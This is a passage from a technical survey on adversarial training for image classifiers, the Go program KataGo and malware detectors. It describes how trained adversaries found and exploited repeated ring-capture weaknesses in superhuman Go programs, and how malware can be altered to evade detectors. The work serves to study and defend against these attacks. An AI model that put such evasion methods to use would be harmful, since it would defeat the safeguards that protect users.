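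$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ are six strengths of the attack, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy at each. $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy the team could get at that strength by training a standard network on attack $A$. Suppose a network's six accuracies are 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0%, and those of the networks trained on $A$ are 85, 80, 75, 70, 60 and 30%. The sums are 240 and 400, so the score is 60. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained on the attack, whose accuracy may still be far from perfect.

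The team trained 48 networks and averaged each one's scores over six attacks: fog, snow, patterned noise, warping, changes to the numbers stored in a JPEG file, and pixel changes with a limited sum. The results for networks trained on the usual per-pixel changes were:

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on per-pixel attack | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
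| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on per-pixel attacks clearly helps against other attacks when the budget is small. Beyond a budget of about 8/255, networks keep improving against the attack they train on but get worse against the rest. A developer who tested only per-pixel attacks would have picked the network trained at 16/255, which does worse against the other attacks than the one trained at 4/255 and loses another 9 points of clean accuracy.

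Networks trained against attacks limited by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) did better, with an average score of up to 50.7. Their scores improved substantially against every attack except fog. This limit lets the attacker spread the change over the whole image or concentrate it, and that variety may be why the training helped more against other attacks. Training on per-pixel and Euclidean attacks together took twice the compute and raised the average only to 50.9.

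### ImageNet-UA with larger networks

The 2023 revision of the paper by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) replaced the test with a larger one. Its code contains nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and the main test on ImageNet uses eight. One overlays rings like wood grain, another adds coloured polygons, and a third shifts the colours within horizontal bars. All of them run PGD on a distortion's settings rather than directly on the pixels. The benchmark forbids training on the test attacks and requires that attackers can compute gradients through the defence. A study with human participants checked that the distortions left the images' content intact.

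The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 4/255 per-pixel attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | per-pixel, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | per-pixel, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
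| ViT-base | per-pixel, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2, the network with the highest score, had no adversarial training and learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassifies every image under the per-pixel attack, yet it scores almost twice as high on the new attacks as the ResNet-50 trained against per-pixel attacks. A leaderboard for a single threat model would rank these networks very differently.

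But adversarial training still helps when the network stays the same. An ordinary ConvNeXt of about the same size as the one in the table has a UA2 of 9.7% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, so training on pixel changes more than doubled UA2 and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 8 points. DINOv2 is larger than the adversarially trained networks and saw far more data, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of what adversarial training would add to DINOv2.

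The average also hides large differences between attacks. The pixel-trained ConvNeXt classifies 47.9% of images correctly under the wood-grain attack but 2.5% under the polygon attack. DINOv2 gets 46.2% right under the polygon attack but 14.2% under the snow attack. A real attacker can choose the distortion, and accuracy against one who does can't be higher than accuracy under the worst single attack, which is at most 14.2% for DINOv2 and 2.5% for the ConvNeXt.

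Randomly altering training images is a simple way to improve the score. PixMix, one such method, reaches only 15.0% by itself on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. When Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with pixel training at 8/255, the score rose from 41.4% to 47.4%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to 87.1%, whereas most of the other repairs reduce it.

### Why resisting one attack can mean failing another

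A small example shows how two threat models can conflict. Classifier A uses one feature, which has a value of 1 and a weight of 1, so its score is 1. Classifier B uses 100 features, each with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1, so its score is 2. Both answer "yes" when the score is above zero, and "yes" is the correct answer for this input.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.3. A's score drops to 0.7, so its answer is still right. B's features all fall from 0.2 to −0.1, which takes its score to −1 and makes its answer wrong. Now suppose the attacker can instead change the features by a total of 2, divided in any way. Applying the whole change to A's single feature takes A's score to −1, so A's answer is now wrong. B's score changes by only 0.1 for each unit of change, so it falls to 1.8 and B's answer is still right.

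One compromise in this example is a classifier that uses all 101 features, with a weight of 1.7 on A's feature and 0.1 on each of B's. Its score is 3.7, which the first attacker can lower to 0.19 and the second to 0.3, so the answer stays right in both cases. The margins are thin, and no weighting would work if the attackers' budgets were somewhat larger.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, where one strong feature usually equals the class and many weak ones lean slightly towards it. One attacker may move every feature by twice the size of the weak features' lean, and the other may move the features by a total of 2. If the first attacker reverses all the weak features of an input from class +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak ones point to −1. The second attacker can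 produce the same pattern from an input of class −1 by flipping its strong feature. A classifier cannot tell these two inputs apart, so it must misclassify one of them. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for per-pixel changes and rotations. The proofs concern a task much simpler than recognising photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh do not take them as evidence that real networks must fail in the same way. In their experiments on photographs, the conflict was smaller.

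### Training on several attacks at once

A developer who knows which attacks to expect can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on whichever attack causes the highest loss for each image, and training on all the attacks with the losses averaged. The first method worked slightly better against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. On CIFAR-10, it gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between two attacks, one with a limit on the change to each pixel and the other with a limit on the sum of the changes. Separate networks trained on each attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% on their own attacks, so a single network could have reached 66.2% if defending against one attack did not weaken its defense against the other. When the second attack was replaced with rotations and shifts, the single network reached 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%.

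So joint training mostly works against known attacks. Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 random restarts in their tests on CIFAR-10, although *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) objected that their accuracies might be lower if the attacks restarted from several random points. A more serious problem appeared on handwritten digits. A network trained on three distance measures seemed robust to all of them, but training had masked its gradients for two. Attacks that did not need gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

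An attacker can also combine the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between a smaller rotation and smaller pixel changes, and the accuracy of the network trained on both attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A defence that covers each attack on its own can therefore still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. Each extra attack also adds computation to training, because the developer has to run all of them on every image.

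The benefit of training on several attacks is less clear for attacks left out of training. The gain is probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 30, and added data can match it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a network trained by a method that learns to generate changes for several distance measures, and it scored 51.1% on the eight unfamiliar attacks in the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. They give 21.4% as the best result for single-distance training, but elsewhere in the same paper, a network of the same design trained on Euclidean changes scores 45.8%, and one trained with 50 million synthetic images scores 51.2%.

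### Perceptual distance

A developer can try to describe every change that people would barely notice, instead of listing attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this in 2020 with perceptual adversarial training. They measured the distance between two images by comparing the internal values that the images produce in an image classifier. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The training attack may make any change that keeps the distance small, including some warping, recolouring and pixel noise.

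Kaufmann and colleagues found that, on a hundred ImageNet classes, this method reached a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained with a standard distance. That is a small gain for a method intended to cover everything.

Choosing the budget is one difficulty. Dai and colleagues compared perceptually trained networks on CIFAR-10 under four attacks: per-pixel changes, Euclidean changes, warping and recolouring. With a small perceptual budget, clean accuracy was 86.6%, but the network classified only 2.1% of images correctly under all four attacks. Doubling the budget raised that figure to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%. A stronger search for perceptual changes reduced the accuracy of the network trained with the larger budget to 9.8%, even when the search used half that budget. The training attack must have missed many harmful changes that its threat model allowed.

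### A bound on the loss from a new attack

Dai and colleagues also looked for a way to predict how much worse a new attack can be. They treat a network $f$ as two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier $g$ turns the features into class scores. For the training threat model $S$ and a wider one, $T$, their bound is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

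$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The set $T(x)$ contains every version of the image $x$ that $T$ allows. The variation, $\mathcal{V}$, is the largest distance between the features of two such versions, averaged over images. $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can magnify a difference in features, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the loss can magnify a difference in class scores. The extra loss from a new attack is at most proportional to how far that attack can move the network's features.

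The worst version of an image under $S$ and the worst version under $T$ both belong to $T(x)$, so the distance between their features can't exceed the largest distance in the formula. The classifier multiplies that distance by at most $\sigma$, and the loss function multiplies the result by at most $\rho$. For example, if an attack can separate the features by at most 0.5 on average, $\sigma$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 1, the loss rises by at most 1.

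A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't measure the variation under it, but can measure and reduce the variation under $S$. Dai and colleagues add it to the training objective as a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. For the second, the attack searches for two allowed versions of the image whose features are as far apart as possible, and training reduces the distance between those features.

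This helps against a new attack only if features that move little under $S$ also move little under $T$. Dai and colleagues proved this for linear feature extractors under some conditions, but not for deep networks, so they measured how much features varied in 315 snapshots of networks during training. Doubling the per-pixel budget raised the variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Adding per-pixel changes to small Euclidean ones raised it by a factor of up to 16.12. In that case, the new attack could still easily move the features of a network that had a small penalty in training.

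The penalty improved robustness in practice. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with per-pixel changes of 8/255 was tested on that attack together with larger per-pixel changes, Euclidean changes, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised the share of images that survived every attack from 2.48% to 12.59%, and nearly all the improvement came from warping. Clean accuracy fell by about as much, from 82.83% to 72.91%. The trade-off was better on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where robustness rose from 25.68% to 31.82% and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

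The penalty worked best with perceptual training. With the smaller perceptual budget, it raised the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the budget instead raised the share slightly higher, to 27.8%, but greatly reduced clean accuracy. The penalty also had a drawback, since accuracy under per-pixel changes alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

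Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. *Position* (2024) criticises the field more broadly, arguing that when a defence resists one attack, researchers still understand little about which other attacks it will resist.

### Updating a network when new attacks appear

Nobody can list every attack in advance, so some researchers plan to update the network as new ones appear. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with a network trained on one attack and retrain it briefly whenever another becomes known. In their main test, they first train a CIFAR-10 network on Euclidean changes, then retrain it on warping, per-pixel changes and recolouring in turn.

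The simplest update is to train on the new attack alone, but this reduces the network's accuracy against earlier attacks. After ten passes through the data with warping, accuracy under Euclidean changes fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. When training then switched to per-pixel changes, accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 11.17%.

The proposed remedy penalizes the Euclidean distance between the class scores of a clean image and those of its attacked version. TRADES is similar, but penalizes the divergence between probabilities instead. The justification offered is a bound like the earlier one, but this bound doesn't require the new threat model to include the old one. With the penalty in both the initial training and the update, the first loss shrank from 24 points to under 8.

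The penalty helped even more before any update, when the network had trained only on Euclidean changes. It raised accuracy under warping from 2.08% to 48.23%, and the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. But the first update, which retrained the network on warping and Euclidean changes, undid part of this gain. Accuracy under per-pixel changes, which the network had not yet trained on, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%.

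After all the updates, the results were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Average over four attacks | Survives all four | Total hours | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training from scratch, worst attack per image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 | none |
| Updates on the worst attack per image, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Updates on one sampled attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 | 3.4 |

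The update method in the last row sampled both the old attacks and the new one, choosing those with higher losses more often. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues emphasise that it took less than half as long as training from scratch. Most of the time saved came from updating rather than from the penalty, since updates without the penalty took about as long in total. Those updates also ended with slightly more robustness to all four attacks. The penalty improved accuracy on clean images, provided a much stronger starting point and cut the time for the last update by more than half. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better results than updating. Every method still left almost two thirds of the test images misclassified under at least one of the four known attacks.

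*Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025) also changes how often each attack appears during an update. The method measures the network's robustness to each attack, runs a warm-up phase, and then keeps adjusting the sampling so that robustness to any one attack does not lag behind the rest. The paper reports better overall robustness than earlier methods while maintaining clean accuracy. The attacks are new to the original network, but the update trains on them, so the method is a quick way to add robustness to known attacks, not a defence against unknown ones.

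Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks on one attack and tested them on twelve, including patterns that cover parts of the image. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on per-pixel changes, the training carried over to some patterns much better than to others. The network classified 68.94% of images correctly under patterned noise, 39.44% under coloured polygons and 36.79% under snow. Only 1.31% of images were classified correctly under every one of the twelve attacks. The best penalty for this network used random noise, and it raised that figure to 8.36% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.53% to 78.04%.

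Retraining a network on another type of image change worked better with the main penalty. When a network trained to resist Euclidean changes was then trained on snow, the penalty raised the share of images it classified correctly under both by 7.85 percentage points. When warping was followed by polygons, the gain was 8.66 points. The noise penalty that had helped most in the initial training often made retraining worse.

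### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Training on an attack does not always help against that same attack, though all these repairs depend on it. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) reports a case where it doesn't help. The case requires both little training data and an attack that removes information about the object itself, such as a sticker over part of a road sign, poor lighting or the blur of a moving bird. People can still recognise the object, but every classifier has less information to use.

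The proof is for a linear classifier with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones that are random noise. The useful feature is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, a gap of 12, and the attacker may move it by up to 4.5 towards the other class. If there are only 50 training examples and about a thousand irrelevant features, some combination of the irrelevant features will separate the two classes in the training data by chance.

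The classifier that separates the training examples by the widest margin uses both kinds of feature. Its weights are in the ratio

$$w_{\text{useful}} : w_{\text{noise}} = (r-2\varepsilon) : 2\gamma$$

where $r$ is the gap in the useful feature, $\varepsilon$ is the budget in training, and $\gamma$ is the margin that the irrelevant features achieve by themselves. Suppose $\gamma$ is 4.5. In ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the ratio is 12 to 9, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6 when the total length is fixed at 1. In adversarial training, the attack narrows the gap from 12 to 3. The ratio becomes 3 to 9 and the weights are about 0.32 and 0.95. Because the attack has made the useful feature look less useful, the classifier relies more on noise.

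The attack shrinks the useful feature from 6 to 1.5 on a new example. The feature then contributes 1.2 to the ordinary classifier's score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that classifier is right about 97.7% of the time. In the classifier adversarially trained on this attack, the feature contributes 0.47 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.95, so this classifier is right only 69% of the time. Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this setting the error under attack always rises with the training budget.

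The proof covers only linear classifiers with fewer examples than features, but the same effect appeared with real photographs. On Waterbirds, where a network must tell water birds from land birds, the attack changed the lighting on the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the network slightly less sensitive to lighting but increased its errors on unaltered images by much more, so its robust accuracy fell. With enough images, adversarial training outperformed ordinary training. Scarce data caused the same harm on CIFAR-10, where the attack covered two-by-two pixels with a black mask.

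This is consistent with the results for small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and where the usual attack spreads its changes over the whole picture. It matters more for a developer who has collected a few dozen examples of a new kind of object and wants to protect a classifier against stickers or bad lighting. Before settling on adversarial training, that developer should compare the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one under the same attack. If the ordinary network does better, collecting more photographs will probably help more than training with a stronger attack.

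## A Go program retrained against the strategies that beat it

From 2022 to 2024, researchers used the board game Go to test whether adversarial training could protect KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, from opponents trained to beat it. Go suits this test because an attacker can only make legal moves and the rules determine the winner. With photographs, people can disagree about which changes an attacker may make and whether an altered picture still shows a cat. Go programs can also play each other as often as computing power permits.

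### An attacker that loses to amateurs

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs promising next moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches by trying out sequences of moves and checking where they lead. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training the network to predict the moves that search had picked. By late 2023, it needed only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

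Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker with about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million. Their method resembled KataGo's own training, with three changes:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network but not seeing its weights.
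- The opponent became stronger in stages, from an early version of KataGo without search to the latest version with a lot of it. Against full-strength KataGo, a beginner would almost always lose and learn little.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the version with that rule. The new attacker won 97% of its games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

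The adversary did not win by playing Go well, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned its strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Lantz's *Go Lives* reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 by ordinary play in 2026.

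### Groups that form a loop

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points beside it and removes the whole ring from the board.

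KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. But its estimated probability of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

KataGo's creator offers an explanation for the program's weakness in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The rules of thumb for judging whether an ordinary group is safe fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges the loops. Loops can fool people too, but people usually learn the idea from a few examples.

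### Adding positions from known attacks

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the loop attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, but kept it small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

The May 2023 version of the retrained KataGo, playing without any search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the retrained KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

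Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the May 2023 attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December version at 4,096 visits, using another variant of the ring.

Another attacker, trained from an early snapshot that did not yet use the ring, developed a different attack, called the "gift" attack. KataGo gives up two stones where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

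KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore spent nine rounds alternating between training a defender against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new defender. OpenAI has since used a similar approach for language models. In each round, 18% of the Go defender's games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself to preserve its general strength. The final defender was still superhuman, but it lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo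 it had started from.

The defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had trained against, including the original one. The ninth-round attacker, which the defender had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. That attacker also won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never played in training. The two kinds of retraining had evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

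Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The first leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo builds a long ring with gaps that the attacker can threaten to split. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. The second, which passes for its first few moves and then forms a ring, won 91%.

Tseng and colleagues classify the attack with the gaps as a complex form of the ring attack, although *Adversarial policies in Go* calls it "qualitatively new". Every attacker from the nine rounds also used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others, but each variation could be a new problem for the network.

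### A different network architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Its developer had suggested that this might lead the network to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it through self-play, without adversarial training, and it won two of three games against professionals.

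The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never trained against one. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. Black should win one position on a smaller board, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. Moving one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, although a deeper transformer might do better.

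Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates the two kinds of layer. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The recorded games were fixed, so this result is more comparable to the 2.5% for the original attacker than to the 78% for an attacker that had adapted.

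The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give stronger analysis and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better ordinary play is weak evidence that they resist ring attacks, since KataGo was already far better than any human when the original attacker beat it.

### What the attackers spent

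The table gives the results for newly trained attackers, with the original attack on undefended KataGo for comparison. The compute column shows each attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute | Winning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | Original ring |
| Added positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | Ring variant |
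| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | Ring with a nearly fixed shape inside |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% | Gift |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | Larger, oblong ring |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | Ring with a small group inside |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% | Ring with gaps to split |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% | Ring after early passes |
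| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | Ring on a crowded board |

These shares include the defender's ordinary Go training and the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The 467% figure is so high because the transformer had little training, while its attacker started from one that had already been trained extensively. The attacker's extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

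*Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, says that new attacks took more compute to find because of the defences. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker. But that total includes training inherited from the May 2023 attacker, and someone who already had that attacker needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's own training compute.

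Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the defenders to stop them took 282, so the attack side used 18 times as much compute. Defending against a known attack takes little compute compared with finding it, but a defender who wants to stay ahead of new attacks has to find them too.

### What the Go results isolate

An unseen attack on an image classifier can make a kind of change that the training threat model left out. This cannot happen in Go, where the threat model contains every legal sequence of moves. The search for attacks during training had missed the new ones. A perfect solution to the min-max problem would have covered them, so the failures came from imperfect training rather than too narrow a threat model.

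KataGo was far stronger than any human, so the failures do not reflect a lack of general ability. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well normally and playing well under attack, unlike the artificial classification task in which Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict exists. Tseng and colleagues also estimate that an amateur can find the right defence to these attacks virtually every time. The remaining explanation is that the network did not generalise from its training examples to close variants of them.

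### Whether more search would help

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The attackers that won 81% and 91% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The gift attack's win rate also falls quickly above 1,024 visits. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift attack and the attack with gaps work by delaying the loss until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That explanation fits the gift attack poorly, because the loss comes only a few moves after the mistake.

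In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the stronger ring attackers kept winning against much deeper search. At 65,536 visits, the one trained against the May 2024 version still won 56% of games, and the ninth-round attacker won 42%. The original attacker won 72% of 50 games against undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Adding search to adversarial training helps, but at practical speeds it does not remove the vulnerability.

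### Whether more rounds would help

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, KataGo would take too much compute to exploit. Results against later versions offer little support for this. Further training of an attacker took 1,155 GPU-days to reach a 47% win rate against the May 2023 version, 1,098 to reach 65% against the December 2023 version, and 293 to reach 75% against the May 2024 version, which had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the first. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second run was slow partly because of bad luck, so the drop in compute does not mean that KataGo was becoming easier to attack.

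The nine rounds also showed that an arms race can make defenders look more robust than they are. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier defenders even when they used a lot of search. The weaker attackers had probably got stuck refining a poor strategy, and the defenders had then spent rounds learning to beat it.

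Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because each attack is so easy to stop if it doesn't adapt. They see the effort of finding attacks as the bottleneck. Wu, who is more doubtful, told Go Magic that added examples have corrected the vast majority of positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Loops vary in size, in the free points around them and in the groups they are fighting, and these features combine. Ten features with two options each would give 1,024 cases, but nine rounds of training produce only nine attackers, each of which tends to repeat one strategy.

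The results on smaller boards fit this explanation. None of the attackers could make its special strategy work on boards smaller than 11 by 11, which have far fewer positions to cover, although the attackers had trained mostly on full-size boards.

Tseng and colleagues suggest searching for attacks with less compute by attacking the network's internal values instead of playing out full games, much as developers attack a language model's embeddings. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They did not test any of these ideas. Updating the defender during the attacker's training would also change the threat model, because all the attackers in these experiments trained against a frozen defender.

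## Malware and intrusion detectors

Malware detectors classify programs as harmful or harmless, and intrusion detectors do the same for network traffic. Attackers have a strong incentive to alter their programs or traffic to evade detection. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that most defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly on malware, with adversarial training as the exception. But the recipe used for images needs changes first. In *How to train your antivirus* (2024), Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who worked on a model used by a well-known antivirus company, write that adversarial training is "not applicable out of the box".

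### File changes and feature changes

Any small change to a picture's pixels gives another picture, but changing a byte's value in a program file from 100 to 101 can change an instruction into a different one. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, warn that changing a single byte without accounting for the others would probably make the whole program useless.

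Many detectors work from features, a list of numbers that describe a program or a stretch of traffic, rather than from the raw bytes. An attack can alter the program itself (a file change), and the detector then computes new features from it. An attack can also alter only the numbers (a feature change), but there may be no real program or traffic that matches them.

Suppose a traffic record lists 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A feature attack that may change each number by up to 4% could lower the total to 4,800 and raise the average to 520. No real traffic could produce that record, because 10 packets averaging 520 bytes add up to 5,200 bytes.

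The min-max formula can take this into account if the attacker chooses among programs instead of numbers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z'\in\mathcal{V}(z)}L(\theta,\psi(z'),y)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a program, $\mathcal{V}(z)$ is the set of altered versions that still do the same job, and $\psi$ turns a program into features. Gradients show which features to change, but there is usually no way to invert $\psi$ to get a program with the new features. *REPLICANT* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting the search to program edits whose effect on the features is known in advance.

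*Phantomware* (2026) points out that $\mathcal{V}(z)$ may contain no version of the program that fools the detector, so no generator can guarantee an evading sample to train on. The detector would then already catch every version in $\mathcal{V}(z)$, but a failed search doesn't prove this, because the attack may have been too weak, as with images.

An altered program must still run, but according to Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, the changes must also look plausible and survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. For example, an attack that only adds unused parts to a file has no effect if the detector strips them out.

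### Training on altered programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Their collection held 278,316 programs, about half malicious. They used three attacks that leave a program working. One swaps instructions for equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes that never run. All three use the network's gradients to choose the most misleading edits.

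The instruction-swapping attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program, so making the 220,000 altered programs needed for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The team cut a pass to between one and ten days by limiting each instruction-swapping or code-moving attack to at most ten rounds instead of 200, fixing slow code and running more than 140 attacks in parallel. Each batch contained four original programs and four altered ones.

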